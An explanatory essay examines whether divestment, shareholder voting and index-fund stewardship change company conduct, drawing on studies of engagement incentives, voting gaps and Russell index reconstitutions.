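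The model also assumes that everyone knows how large the harm is, but at most companies the managers know more than the shareholders and have different interests. Voting on whether to slow development of a new product would be even harder, because shareholders would have to judge a harm that might never happen. Investors who count the harm but ignore the cost of preventing it would vote for too many restrictions. The model also assumes that a company produces just as much after it cleans up. If a company slows down and a careless rival takes its customers, the benefit to society is smaller than *h*.

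Finally, the effect of a successful vote may not last. A selfish bidder can offer shareholders slightly more than the clean company's market price, buy it and make it pollute again. Each small shareholder accepts because their refusal alone would not stop the takeover. Broccardo and colleagues add that takeover defences now make it hard to buy an American company when most shareholders object, so the risk in the United States is smaller than the theory alone suggests.

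### Rewarding companies that reform

Supporters of divestment can reply that investors should sell selectively. An investor who excludes every oil company gives none of them a reason to reform, because a company that cleans up gets excluded anyway. Suppose a cleaner process would lower a company's share price by $1, but responsible investors would raise it by $2 by buying the shares. A manager who adopts the process loses $1 a share if those investors exclude the whole industry, but gains $1 a share if they buy companies that adopt it.

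Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier (2022) analyse tilting, the strategy of holding the best companies in a bad industry, in *Socially Responsible Divestment*. In a March 2023 version of the paper, they argued that tilting may work better than blanket exclusion. The current abstract is more cautious, because the investor in the model cannot commit to future trades. Holding a reformed company rewards its reform but also helps it to expand, which increases the harm it still does. An investor who cares strongly about harm would therefore exclude the company even after it reformed, and managers who expect this would not reform. In the model, reform happens only when the investor's social concern is neither too weak nor too strong.

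Tilting also depends on the price effect that Berk and van Binsbergen find to be small. In the example above, tilting works because responsible investors can move the share price by $2, which is more than the reform costs. If they can move it by only a few cents, managers will ignore them unless the reform is nearly free.

In *Exit or Voice?*, Saint-Jean (2025) tested both kinds of pressure on 1,910 American companies, using the holdings and votes of 1,995 mutual funds from 2013 to 2020. The study classed a fund as an exit fund if it was not an index fund and favoured companies with good social ratings, and as a voice fund if its fund company had supported more than 85% of the social proposals that management opposed. The main measure of conduct was news reports of recent misbehaviour, such as discrimination or fraud.

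Companies that behave well may attract responsible funds, so Saint-Jean looked at what happened when funds had to sell because their clients withdrew money. When withdrawals forced voice funds to sell 1% of a company's shares, the probability of a scandal over the next year rose by almost 30%. Scandals were rare to begin with, occurring at about 2.5% of companies in a given quarter. Forced sales by exit funds had no effect on average. They had an effect at companies where the chief executive's wealth depended heavily on the share price, as the models of exit predict, but it was smaller than the effect of voice.

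Client withdrawals might coincide with trouble at the companies, so Saint-Jean studied withdrawals that had an outside cause. The French bank Natixis lost over $300 million in 2018 on bets on South Korean shares, then cut its holdings of US equity funds by almost half. Scandals later increased at companies if Natixis had owned much of the voice funds invested in them, but only where directors did not serve staggered terms. Companies also responded more to voice when more of their directors were up for re-election. Both patterns suggest that directors listen to shareholders who can threaten their jobs.

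The result for voice held when Saint-Jean used only index funds, which makes it some of the most direct evidence that shareholders who cannot sell may influence how companies behave. However, these index funds nearly always supported social proposals and voted very differently from US funds as a whole. Scandals are also an imperfect test of goals that cost profit. A company's shares fell by about 1% after a scandal, so preventing scandals may have been in every shareholder's interest.

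### When dearer capital makes a polluter worse

If divestment did raise the cost of capital substantially, it could make polluting companies pollute more for each unit they produce, according to *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026). Cleaner equipment usually costs a lot at once and pays off over many years. Suppose an upgrade costs $100 million now and returns $150 million in five years. That return is worth $102 million today if the company's cost of capital is 8%, but only $97 million if it is 9%, so the company would upgrade only at the lower rate. Hartzmark and Shue give the example of Ørsted, a wind-power developer that cancelled two large projects in New Jersey in 2023. The head of its American business blamed an unexpected rise in the cost of capital. A higher cost of capital would also make companies less likely to fund safety work whose only benefit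 is preventing an accident years later.

To measure this, Hartzmark and Shue compared companies' greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of sales before and after changes in their financing costs. According to Powell's account of the 2026 version, which covers companies listed in the United States from 2002 to 2020, the most polluting fifth of companies emitted 6.2 more tonnes per million dollars of sales when their cost of capital rose by one percentage point. The least polluting fifth showed no significant response. Few of these changes in financing costs came from divestment, so the study assumes that companies would react to divestment in the same way. Companies might react differently if they expected investors to return once they cut their emissions. Hartzmark and Shue find little sign of such a reward, because sustainable funds mostly favoured companies that were already clean.

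The effect is modest. The polluting company in the paper's worked example emits 1,309 tonnes per million dollars of sales, so an extra 6.2 tonnes is an increase of about 0.5%. If divestment raises the cost of capital by only half a basis point, as Berk and van Binsbergen estimate, the increase in emissions is negligible. Hartzmark and Shue take no position on how much divestment has changed financing costs. They cite several studies that find it has, but describe that conclusion as contentious.

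Total emissions can still fall if a higher cost of capital makes the polluter shrink. The worked example has one polluting and one clean company, each with $35 billion in sales, and a gap of one percentage point between their costs of capital. If investors avoid the whole polluting industry, its customers have few alternatives and buy almost as much as before, so total emissions rise by 83,720 tonnes. If investors favour cleaner companies within the industry, customers switch to them and emissions fall by 18,326 tonnes. Both changes are tiny compared with the polluter's 46 million tonnes, and the direction depends on how readily customers switch. The example supports tilting towards cleaner companies over excluding a whole industry, but gives little reason to expect much from either. A large enough rise in the cost of capital would eventually close the polluter down, but what it makes would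 also be lost.

### Selling old shares and refusing new money

All of these estimates concern shares that already exist. When a company issues new shares or borrows, the money goes to the company, so an investor who declines to take part withholds money from it. But Berk and van Binsbergen argue that refusing to fund a profitable project changes little, because other investors will step in. They expect investors to have more effect by funding worthwhile projects that would lose money, since nobody else would pay for them.

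Their argument is weaker when few other investors are available. Suppose a company needs $10 billion and investors with $5 billion refuse to fund it. If willing investors had $50 billion to offer before the refusal, the company can still raise the money easily. If they had only $12 billion, the company is $3 billion short and must offer better terms or stop the project. Broccardo and colleagues cite a review of research that found divestment had little or no lasting effect on the prices of listed shares, but that exit from other kinds of assets can affect valuations and the cost of capital. So refusal is more promising against a company that needs very large sums from a few backers, as some AI developers may.

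An investor who provides new money can also set conditions, such as a seat on the board or a limit on how the company uses the cash. The investor can then press for changes while credibly threatening to walk away, and doesn't have to win a shareholder vote. An index fund has little of this power. It normally buys a company's shares only after they enter the index, and if the company later issues more, the fund generally has to buy some to keep its holdings in proportion.

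## Why would an investor who cannot sell make an effort?

An index manager usually pays for engagement out of its fees, while any resulting rise in a company's value goes to the fund's clients and to every other shareholder. Bebchuk, Cohen and Hirst (2017) argued that index managers therefore have little reason to try. They thought that activist hedge funds, which have "substantially better incentives", could make up for only part of the shortfall.

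### What a manager earns from a better company

Suppose talks with a $100 billion company raise its value by 1%, or $1 billion. An index manager whose funds hold 8% of the shares gains its clients $80 million. If it charges them 0.05% a year, its own income rises by $40,000 a year. An active manager with 1% of the shares and a fee of 0.6% gains its clients only $10 million but earns an extra $60,000 a year.

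The extra fees continue in later years, so the index manager can justify spending more than one year's worth on the talks. Brav and colleagues assume that the extra fees grow by 5% a year and discount them at 10%, which makes each extra dollar of yearly fees worth $20 today. On these assumptions, the manager could spend up to $800,000, or 1% of its clients' gain, without losing money.

Brav and colleagues also compare investors with equal stakes. In their example, each investor owns 4% of a $10 billion company. When the company becomes 1% more valuable, each stake gains $4 million. The last row applies their method to a fee of 0.15%, about the middle of the range for index managers.

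| Who holds the 4% stake | Fee | Value today of the investor's or manager's own gain |
|---|---|---|
| A person investing their own money | None | $4 million |
| Hedge fund | 1.5% a year, plus 20% of returns above the market | $1.76 million |
| Active mutual fund | 0.5% a year | $400,000 |
| Index fund | 0.15% a year | $120,000 |

The average hedge-fund campaign that ends in a contested vote over directors costs $10.7 million, according to an estimate by Gantchev cited by Brav and colleagues. To recover that sum, the hedge fund in the table would have to raise the company's value by about 6%, and the index manager would have to raise it by almost 90%.

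In a starker example from Bebchuk and Hirst (2018), *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, a manager's funds hold $1 billion of a company's shares, and engagement would raise their value by 0.1%, or $1 million. The manager charges a fee of 0.5%, so it would spend no more than $5,000 to achieve this. The example counts only one year's fees, which understates the incentive, but it also assumes a fee at least twice what any of the Big Three charged on average. With a fee of 0.1% and the multiple of 20, the limit would be $20,000, still only 2% of the clients' gain.

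### Rivals that own the same shares

Active managers can also hope that good results will attract new clients. In Brav and colleagues' framework, a manager's yearly payoff from a 1% rise in a company's value is

*f* × A × 1% × [*w* + λ × (*w* − *v*)].

Here *f* is the fee, A is the fund's assets, *w* is the company's weight in the fund and *v* is its weight in the index. λ is the percentage by which new money increases the fund's assets when the fund beats the index by one percentage point. An index fund holds each company at its index weight, so *w* − *v* is zero and the fund attracts no new money by beating the index.

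Suppose the active manager in the first example runs a $25 billion fund, so its $1 billion holding is 4% of it, and the company makes up 0.2% of the index. The 1% rise then puts the fund 0.038 percentage points ahead of the index. In *The Economics of Investor Engagement*, Heath, Macciocchi and Ringgenberg (2025) use an estimate of about 1.16 for λ, which implies about $11 million of new money and another $66,000 a year in fees. This brings the active manager's gain to $126,000 a year, about three times the index manager's.

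If an index fund manager's engagement raises a company's value, competing funds that track the same index get the same rise without doing any work. Bebchuk and Hirst conclude that competition among index managers adds "precisely zero" incentive to engage. A manager that raised its fee to pay for engagement would leave its own clients with lower returns than its rivals' clients.

The index manager still earns the $40,000 a year directly. Brav and colleagues point out that one of two index managers with identical portfolios may still find engagement worth its cost while the other does nothing. Better returns on the whole index could also persuade people to save more, which would bring new money to index funds generally.

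*The New Titans of Wall Street* (Fisch, Hamdani and Davidoff Solomon, 2019) replies that index funds compete with active funds too, and would lose clients if they performed worse. Bebchuk and Hirst answer that improving a company helps some active funds more than it helps index funds. In the example above, the rise adds 0.04% to the active fund and 0.002% to an index fund, so the index manager's work would help a competitor outperform it. Active funds that own little of the company would fall behind the index fund, but an index manager cannot count on those being its main competitors.

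### When the company is also a customer

An index manager that opposes a company's executives may also lose business, because companies choose who administers their employees' retirement plans and which funds those plans offer. Bebchuk and Hirst report that these plans accounted for between 14% and 20% of the US client assets of each of the Big Three in 2017. A manager that expects to earn $5,000 from opposing a company will keep quiet if it expects to lose more than that in business.

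Bebchuk and Hirst cite several studies in which fund managers with more retirement-plan business voted more often with management. The Big Three try to prevent such influence by separating the staff who vote from the staff who look after corporate clients. This may stop favours to particular clients, but Bebchuk and Hirst worry more about a general policy of deference, which would please every company at once. They add that managers with so many votes may fear a political backlash if they use those votes forcefully.

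Vanguard is unusual because its own funds own it and it doesn't appear to seek a profit. Bebchuk and Hirst assume it wants to grow instead. Spending more on engagement wouldn't win it clients from other index funds, so wanting to grow gives it little reason to do so.

### Whether size makes up for low fees

Other researchers find stronger incentives because the largest index managers own so much. Lewellen and Lewellen (2022) estimate in *Institutional Investors and Corporate Governance* that in 2017 the average institution gained $129,000 a year in fees when one of its holdings rose by 1%. The estimate includes fees on new client money and ranges from $19,600 for small companies to $307,600 for large ones. Brav and colleagues put the figure for five major index managers at $133,000, very little of it from new money.

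At a fee of 0.15%, a manager would need a holding of almost $9 billion to gain $133,000 a year from a 1% rise in its value. The four mainly passive managers that Heath and colleagues studied held an average of $551 million in each US company, and a 1% rise in a holding of that size would earn them less than $10,000 a year. Lewellen and Lewellen's estimate therefore probably describes index managers' incentives at very large companies, not at most of the companies they own.

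Kahan and Rock (2020), in *Index Funds and Corporate Governance*, argue that size also makes engagement cheaper and more effective. An index manager that has studied how boards should be elected can use the answer at thousands of companies, and its votes are more likely to decide a close result. Allowing for this extra influence, they calculate that Vanguard has as much incentive to vote carefully as a person who directly owned a twelfth as many shares. But they think hedge funds and large active managers can often judge a particular company's performance better, because they employ analysts who study it. Index managers therefore have more reason to promote general rules than to investigate a single company, which they would have to do to judge whether it tests a product properly.

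*Ownership concentration and institutional investors' governance through voice and exit* reports, from interviews, that the cost of engagement had become "negligible" for the largest index managers. A low cost removes one obstacle to engagement, but it could also mean these managers put little work into each company.

### A few dozen people for thousands of companies

Heath and colleagues studied eleven large managers, four of them mainly passive, which employed an average of 36 stewardship staff, the people who handle voting and engagement. The average manager held shares in 2,696 US companies, or about 75 for each member of staff, and engaged with 318 of them a year. If two-thirds of staff time goes to those 318, as Heath and colleagues assume, each would get about 18 working days a year, and each of the rest little more than one. The true figures are probably lower, because many of these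 teams also cover foreign companies.

Bebchuk and Hirst's earlier estimates were lower. According to Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management*, they estimated that BlackRock spent less than four days of staff time and $5,000 a year for each $1 billion it held in a company, and that Vanguard and State Street each spent less than two days and $2,500. Each of the three spent under 0.2% of its fee income on stewardship, according to Brav and colleagues. The staff-time estimates assume that each company gets attention in proportion to the value of the holding, so a company in serious trouble may get much more than they suggest.

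### What managers' choices reveal

To estimate what managers expect from engagement, Heath and colleagues looked at which companies the managers approached. They matched the companies named in the managers' reports for 2019–2023 to the managers' holdings, which gave 102,499 combinations of manager, company and year. Managers engaged with 3% of the companies in which they held $10 million or less, and 86% of those in which they held $10 billion or more. For all but the smallest and largest holdings, index managers engaged less often than active managers with the same amount invested.

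In the study's model, a manager engages if

κ × *b* × H > *c*,

apart from a random term for what the manager privately knows. H is the value of its holding, *b* is the fraction by which engagement raises the company's value, and *c* is the cost. κ is how much the manager eventually collects in fees from each extra dollar its holding is worth, about 6 cents for the mainly passive managers and 21 cents for the active ones. The choices reveal only how large *b* is relative to *c*, so Heath and colleagues set the average cost at $10,000, based on staff pay and a conversation with one of the managers.

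On average, managers behaved as if each engagement raised a company's value by 0.3 to 0.4 basis points. The estimate was slightly higher for index managers (0.44) than for active ones (0.32), so the study attributes index managers' lower effort to their fees rather than to a lack of skill. For small companies, the main estimate was 7.4 basis points, but an alternative version of the model gave about 3. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Economics of Investor Engagement*, which summarizes an earlier draft, puts the small-company estimate at 5.5.

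These averages imply that an index manager with 8% of both a large company and a small one would often approach the large company and ignore the small one, even where engagement would do proportionally more good at the small one.

| | $100 billion company | $500 million company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rise in value | 0.28 basis points | 7.4 basis points |
| Gain to all shareholders | $2.8 million | $370,000 |
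| Gain to the manager's clients | $224,000 | $29,600 |
| Gain to the manager | about $14,100 | about $1,900 |
| Cost of engagement | $6,858 | $11,879 |

The estimates measure what managers seem to expect, and Heath and colleagues do not claim that engagement has these effects. In total, the estimates imply that the eleven managers spent $27.7 million in 2022 and created $9.7 billion of value, or $350 for every dollar spent. Either shareholders are missing a very large opportunity, or managers often engage for reasons other than the expected rise in value. For example, companies may ask their largest shareholders for meetings, and the study cannot fully separate the effect of these requests from that of the managers' own incentives.

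The calculation also assumes that engagement attracts new money to index managers, which Bebchuk and Hirst deny. Without that assumption, κ would be about half as large for index managers, and engagement would need to have roughly twice the effect on company value to explain the same choices. Fees alone don't easily explain the differences between managers. BlackRock and Wellington, an active manager, both charge about 0.21% on average. Yet BlackRock engaged with 21% of its companies a year and Wellington with 47%, although BlackRock's average holding was more than twice as large.

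### Which shareholders index funds replace

Index funds that make little effort weaken oversight only if the previous owners would have done more. Brav and colleagues therefore ask whose shares index funds are taking over. Suppose an index fund acquires 5% of the $100 billion company from 100,000 people who each own $50,000 of shares. A 1% rise would have earned each person $500, too little to justify organising a campaign. An index manager charging 0.05% would earn $25,000 a year from the same rise, so the company now has a shareholder with more reason to act.

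If the shares came from one active manager charging 0.6%, the yearly reward for engagement would fall from $300,000 to $25,000. If they came from ten such managers holding 0.5% each, each would have earned $30,000, so the change would make less difference. Brav and colleagues describe a model by Corum, Malenko and Malenko in which index funds at first improve oversight because they mainly replace individual investors. Further growth harms oversight because index funds then replace active funds and competition lowers the fees of both.

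Heath and colleagues get a more favourable result when they simulate index managers taking over 80% of active managers' holdings. The value managers expect to create through engagement rises by about $7 billion, but $6.3 billion of this comes from the active managers, which become much more effective as they shrink. This is a long extrapolation from data on seven active managers. In another simulation, BlackRock buys the active manager Robeco, and the expected value falls by over $200 million because Robeco's engagement disappears.

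### Owning both the polluter and the victim

Engagement can benefit an investor by making one company more valuable. Universal owners may also want a company to give up profit if its conduct costs their other holdings more than the profit is worth to them. James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed this idea in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), and the legal scholar Madison Condon later applied it to climate change.

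Suppose a chemical company saves $100 million by discharging waste into a river, and a brewery downstream loses $300 million. An investor who owns 5% of the chemical company and none of the brewery gains $5 million from the discharge. An investor who owns 5% of both companies gains the same $5 million but loses $15 million on the brewery, so it is $10 million worse off and should want the discharge to stop. Unlike the altruistic investors in Broccardo and colleagues' model, it doesn't need to care about anyone else to want this.

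Jeffrey Gordon applies similar reasoning to risk in his proposal for "systematic stewardship". A failed product at one company hardly affects a fund that owns shares in thousands, but a banking crisis lowers the value of nearly all its holdings. In Brav and colleagues' summary, Gordon argues that managers of highly diversified funds should concentrate on such market-wide risks instead of problems at single companies.

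This motive applies only to harm that lowers the value of the investor's portfolio. If $225 million of the damage fell on households and only $75 million on the brewery, the investor with 5% of both companies would gain $1.25 million from the discharge, though society would lose just as much. The same motive can also give shareholders a reason to oppose competition, since a price war between two companies they own may reduce the combined profits. Lewellen and Lewellen find that institutions often gain when a company's competitors do well, but that this effect is modest in the most concentrated industries.

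### Why a manager may not act like a universal owner

An index manager's funds don't all own the same companies. A chemicals fund may hold 1% of the chemical company and none of the brewery, so ending the discharge would cost its clients $1 million. The manager has duties to each fund separately and cannot simply sacrifice one fund's returns to raise another's. Yet the Big Three's central stewardship teams make most of these decisions for all their funds. The chemical company's directors must also consider shareholders who own no shares in the brewery.

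Clients of the same fund may disagree too. Someone who plans to sell next year has little to gain from preventing damage twenty years from now, while a younger client may have a lot. Some clients will accept lower returns for a social benefit and others won't. Heath and colleagues cite a survey in which even funds dedicated to environmental and social goals said they would not give up a single basis point of expected return to pursue those goals. A universal owner can reply that stopping the discharge raises the return on the whole portfolio, but it has to convince clients that the brewery will gain more than the chemical company loses.

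Even if every client agreed, the manager would bear very little of the loss. The discharge costs its clients $10 million, but at a fee of 0.05% it costs the manager only $5,000 a year, and rival index managers with the same holdings would share the benefit of stopping it. Concern for its reputation may lead the manager to do more. Kahan and Rock think the Big Three have a strong interest in being seen as responsible, though Bebchuk and Hirst object that clients can't easily tell good stewardship from the appearance of it. By contrast, a pension fund that invested its own money and owned 1% of each company would lose $2 million from the discharge. It would have reason to spend up to that amount on stopping it, whether or not it could sell its shares.

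## Are companies with more index-fund owners run differently?

If low fees give index managers little reason to make an effort, companies might face less pressure as index funds buy more of their shares. But the managers' large blocks of votes might outweigh this. Researchers have tried to find out which effect is stronger by studying companies' governance, which includes board make-up, takeover defences, shareholders' voting rights and executive pay. Two groups used versions of the same natural experiment and reached opposite conclusions.

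### Why a plain comparison misleads

Between 1998 and 2014, index funds' share of the US stock market roughly quadrupled. Company boards also became more independent during this period, but at least partly because the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require most directors of a listed company to be independent of its management.

Comparing companies within a single year doesn't solve the problem. A founder who keeps half the shares leaves fewer for index funds to buy, and probably also prefers a friendly board. The company would then have few index-fund owners and a weak board, though neither caused the other. Governance can also affect index-fund ownership, because a fund that holds only a sample of its index may choose well-governed companies.

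Researchers need companies that differ in index ownership for a reason unrelated to how they are run. The rules of the index provider Russell provide such a reason. Until 2006, Russell ranked American companies by market value at the end of each May, put the largest 1,000 in the Russell 1000 and put the next 2,000 in the Russell 2000. The companies ranked 990th and 1,010th are almost the same size, so small movements in share prices determine which index each one joins.

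An index fund owns the same fraction of every company in its index, but that fraction differs between the two indexes. *Passive Investors, Not Passive Owners* (Appel, Gormley and Keim, 2016) cites estimates for 2004.

| | Russell 1000 | Russell 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Money in funds that track the index | $84.9 billion | $38.9 billion |
| Value of all companies in the index | $12,002 billion | $1,237 billion |
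| Fraction of each company these funds own | 0.71% | 3.14% |

These funds' combined stake in a company that fell just below the cutoff would have risen by about 2.4 percentage points, whatever its directors had done.

### Evidence that index funds improve governance

For each year from 1998 to 2006, Appel and colleagues compared the 250 companies with the smallest weights in the Russell 1000 with the 250 with the largest weights in the Russell 2000. On average, index funds owned a 66% larger share of the companies in the Russell 2000 group. Vanguard, State Street and Barclays (which then owned the iShares index funds) were each about two-thirds more likely to hold over 5% of a company in that group. Active funds owned about the same share of companies in both groups.

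The analysis first estimates how much membership of the Russell 2000 raises index ownership among companies of similar size. The increase is about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely companies typically differ). The analysis then attributes any difference in governance to that extra ownership. For example, if boards just below the line were 0.35 standard deviations more independent, the estimated effect of a full standard deviation of index ownership would be 0.7 standard deviations. This is valid only if membership of the index affects governance solely through index ownership.

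| Outcome | Average | Effect of one standard deviation more index ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Independent directors, as a share of the board | 65% | 0.65–0.76 standard deviations higher |
| Chance of removing a poison pill in a year | 4% | 3.3–3.8 percentage points higher |
| Chance of easing limits on special meetings in a year | 0.6% | 2.4–2.7 percentage points higher |
| Chance of having dual-class shares | 13% | About one standard deviation lower |
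| Votes for management's proposals | 85% | About 0.75 standard deviations lower |
| Votes for shareholders' governance proposals | 36% | About 0.5 standard deviations higher |

A poison pill is a defence that dilutes the stake of anyone who buys more than a set fraction of the company, often 10% to 15%. Shareholders can use a special meeting to remove directors without waiting for the annual one. Companies on the two sides of the line actually differ by about half of each effect in the table.

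Managers faced more opposition in shareholder votes where index funds owned more, which suggests how the funds might have had this influence. The effect on board independence was about four times as large before 2003, when the exchanges had not yet imposed their rule. The changes were ones that an index manager can demand of every company without studying each one. Appel and colleagues found little sign of an effect on borrowing, investment or executives' pay, which call for more knowledge of the particular business. In their main test, they found no effect on profitability, though companies that index funds had owned heavily for longer earned a higher return on their assets.

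Some of the estimates look too large. If 0.6% of companies ease their limits on special meetings each year, and membership of the Russell 2000 raises the chance by about 1.2 percentage points, then nearly every company that eased its limits must have been in the Russell 2000. That could happen, but it means the estimate depends on very few companies.

Index funds may also change how companies are run by helping activist investors. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, a second paper by Appel and colleagues (working paper 2016, journal version 2019), studied activists' campaigns. Where index funds owned more of a company, activists more often fought contested elections for board seats, and were more likely to win seats or get the company sold. The paper attributes this to large index stakes easing the free-rider problem, in which each small shareholder leaves the effort to others. An activist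 can visit a few index managers more easily than it can persuade thousands of small shareholders.

This is surprising because the Big Three rarely vote for challengers. Activists may campaign mainly where they expect index managers' support, and a board may settle early if it fears those managers' votes. The first paper also found slightly fewer hedge-fund campaigns where index funds owned larger stakes, but the result was only weakly significant. Both findings could be true if index ownership makes campaigns rarer but more ambitious.

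### How index funds vote when management is challenged

Other researchers using Russell's indexes found that oversight got worse. In *Do exogenous changes in passive institutional ownership affect corporate governance and firm value?*, Schmidt and Fahlenbrach (2017) studied companies that moved between the two indexes before 2007. According to *Do Index Funds Monitor?* (Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues, 2022), Schmidt and Fahlenbrach found that higher index ownership led to less independent boards and worse acquisitions. They measured each company's change from the year before, so lasting differences between companies could not have produced the result.

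*Do Index Funds Monitor?* shares three of its four authors with the study of engagement incentives in the previous section. It begins with evidence that doesn't depend on Russell, 27 million votes that American funds cast between 2004 and 2018. Management agreed with Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a firm that advises investors on how to vote, on about 90% of them, and on those, index funds and active funds voted almost identically. When ISS and management disagreed, index funds sided with management 54.3% of the time and active funds 47.3%.

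The two kinds of fund own different companies, so Heath and colleagues also compared funds voting at the same company in the same year. The gap grew to 10.1 percentage points. It was 11.3 points on pay, 11.0 on directors, 6.3 on disclosure and 4.8 on takeover defences and similar protections for company managers. Some of the largest index-fund managers say publicly that they oppose these defences and protections.

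The results also fit the argument that low fees discourage effort. Index funds that charged 0.25 percentage points more were 7.2 percentage points less likely to side with management. Among active funds, fees had no clear link to support for management. Index funds that charge more may differ in other ways, so this correlation does not prove that higher fees would change how a fund votes.

The voting gap is well established, but its meaning depends on whether ISS gives good advice. Appel and colleagues cite research by Iliev and Lowry in which index funds were less likely than other funds to follow ISS on advisory shareholder proposals, and take this as a sign that index managers think for themselves. Heath and colleagues regard siding with management as the more passive choice, and cite research by Iliev, Kalodimos and Lowry in which index funds looked up much less information about the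 companies they owned. That finding makes independent judgement a less likely explanation for most of the gap, but it does not show that ISS was right in the disputed votes. The gap therefore measures how much index funds defer to management, not how much harm that deference does.

Index funds may defer to managers partly because the same firms also run active funds. Farizo (2020), in *Essays on Financial Institutions and Advisors*, found that an index fund was more likely to oppose management at companies that the same firm's active funds did not own. Perhaps firms avoid quarrels with executives whom their active managers want to meet. Farizo also found that index funds' influence made proposals more likely to pass and benefited shareholders, so their opposition may still be useful even if they oppose managers less often than active funds do.

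### Whether private talks explain the votes

An index manager might use private meetings to get a company to make changes, then vote with management because it is satisfied. Outsiders cannot observe this directly, so Heath and colleagues looked for signs of it.

Their first test compared the disclosure forms that index and active funds filed. An American investor with more than 5% of a company must file a Schedule 13D if it seeks to influence control of the company, or a shorter Schedule 13G if it doesn't. Among the filings the researchers could match to a single fund, 67 of the 4,079 from active funds were 13Ds, compared with none of the 251 from index funds. At the active funds' rate, index funds would have filed about four, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But index managers hold many meetings with companies without seeking control. Vanguard reported talks with nearly 900 companies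 in twelve months, and the type of form it filed is poor evidence of whether those talks worked.

The second test separated management's proposals from shareholders' proposals. If company managers had adjusted their own proposals to satisfy index funds, the funds should support those proposals more often but have no special reason to oppose proposals from other shareholders. Index funds were 11.7 percentage points more likely than active funds to vote for management proposals that ISS opposed, but they were also 6.9 points more likely to vote against shareholder proposals that management opposed. Private talks could still explain some of the second gap, because an index fund manager that has obtained a promise from a company may think a shareholder proposal on the same subject is unnecessary.

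Heath and colleagues also tested whether disputes became rarer after index funds' stakes rose, as might happen if private talks were resolving them. They found no change in the number of contentious proposals from either side. Shareholders' proposals became 17 percentage points less likely to pass, but this estimate is weakly significant and comes from only 198 observations. Together, the tests do not support the idea that private talks replace opposing votes. They cannot rule out talks about matters that never reach a ballot, which would include most decisions about how a company operates.

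### How often index funds sell, and whether they sell in protest

Appel and colleagues begin their paper with a quote from William McNabb, who as Vanguard's chief executive told companies, "We're going to hold your stock if we like you. And if we don't." But index funds do give up holdings, and some can choose to. According to a summary of an earlier draft by Macciocchi, Heath and colleagues, most large index funds held only a sample of the companies in their index, so they could have threatened to drop a company.

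Heath and colleagues found that index funds were significantly less likely than active funds to exit a holding. In slides from September 2022, after the paper was published, they put the gap at 13.1% to 17.5%. These figures are probably percentage points, since the same slides describe a 10-point gap in voting as "10% more likely". The annual exit rate for index funds differed severalfold between drafts of the paper, so the comparison with active funds is more reliable than any single rate.

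How funds behave after losing a vote matters more for whether managers have anything to fear. Heath and colleagues report in their plain-language summary that active funds responded to losing by selling, whereas index funds did not. This supports the earlier argument that index funds add nothing to the threat of exit, even where a fund's rules would allow it to sell.

### What changed after companies switched indexes

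Heath and colleagues returned to Russell's indexes, using later years, to test whether weaker opposition affected the companies. Before 2007, Russell moved a company to the other index whenever it crossed 1,000th place. From 2007, Russell set a band around that line and moved a company only if it passed the band's far edge. Suppose two Russell 1000 companies fall in value by almost the same amount. One lands just inside the band and stays, while the other lands just outside it and moves to the Russell 2000.

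The study compared companies that switched indexes between 2007 and 2016 with companies that nearly did, from three years before the switch to three years after. When a company moved to the Russell 2000, index funds' stake rose by 1.31 percentage points and active funds' stake fell by 2.21 points. A move in the other direction had roughly the opposite effect.

Top executives' pay then became about 35% less sensitive to the share price at companies that moved to the Russell 2000, and rose by about 75% relative to the company's market value. Both measures moved the other way at companies that joined the Russell 1000. This symmetry makes coincidence less likely, but the effects are very large for a change in who owns 1–2% of the shares. Joining a new index may also affect pay in ways other than through index-fund ownership. Heath and colleagues mention that a move to the Russell 2000 also makes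 a company's shares rise and fall more closely with the market.

The evidence on boards is weaker. The share of independent directors fell by three percentage points after a move to the Russell 2000, or about one fewer independent director at every third company with a ten-member board, but it did not rise after a move to the Russell 1000. Profitability also fell after a move to the Russell 2000 and did not rise after a move to the Russell 1000. Poison pills, limits on special meetings and dual-class shares did not change detectably in either direction.

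### Why the studies disagree

| | Appel and colleagues | Heath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Index membership studied | 1998–2006 | 2007–2016 |
| Comparison | Companies on either side of the line | Each company before and after, against near-switchers |
| Active funds' stake where index funds own more | No difference | Lower |
| Independent directors | More | Slightly fewer |
| Takeover defences | Fewer of some kinds | No change |
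| Dual-class shares | Less common | No change |
| Executives' pay | No clear effect | Higher, and less tied to the share price |

The difference in years could explain part of the disagreement. Index managers had more to gain from demanding independent directors before the exchanges required them. The experiment was also stronger in the early period, when companies just below the line had 66% more index ownership. In the later sample, index funds owned 9.2% of the average company, so an extra 1.31 percentage points was an increase of only about 14%.

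Researchers disagree more seriously about how to choose the companies to compare. Russell assigned companies to an index by their total market value in May, then in June weighted them within it by the value of the shares that outsiders could trade. Wei and Young (2020) argued that choosing companies by the June figures makes the two groups differ from the start, and Heath and colleagues adopt this objection.

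If the line between the Russell 1000 and the Russell 2000 falls at $2 billion, a company worth $2.5 billion whose founder owns 60% has only $1 billion of tradable shares, so it gets a tiny weight near the bottom of the Russell 1000. A company worth $1.9 billion with no large shareholder gets a big weight near the top of the Russell 2000. Comparing the two would suggest that index funds reduce founders' control, even if the funds had no influence. Appel and colleagues adjust for both total value and tradable value, and report similar results when they choose companies by May value instead.

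That alternative is also difficult, because Russell does not publish the May rankings and researchers have to estimate them. Pei and Shen (2017) showed that small errors in such a ranking can make an effect appear where none exists. If size influences governance and researchers measure size imprecisely, their adjustment for size will be too weak, and some of the difference between larger and smaller companies will look like an effect of the index. Heath and colleagues simulated 200 companies for which the true effect was zero, and adding errors to the ranking produced a large false jump at the line.

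They also recreated Appel and colleagues' result for dual-class shares and checked it against what the companies had done. The estimate implied that joining the Russell 2000 made a company 16 percentage points less likely to have such shares, which would mean about 135 fewer companies with them. But only six companies in the recreated sample changed their share structure, and the direction of the change was unrelated to their index. Appel and colleagues have a reason not to compare each company with its own past, since governance may respond to years of index ownership and a before-and-after comparison removes such lasting differences. Even so, six changes are too few to support an effect of that size, so the dual-class result is poor evidence that index funds can weaken a founder's control. The results for poison pills are less open to this objection because they are based on actual removals.

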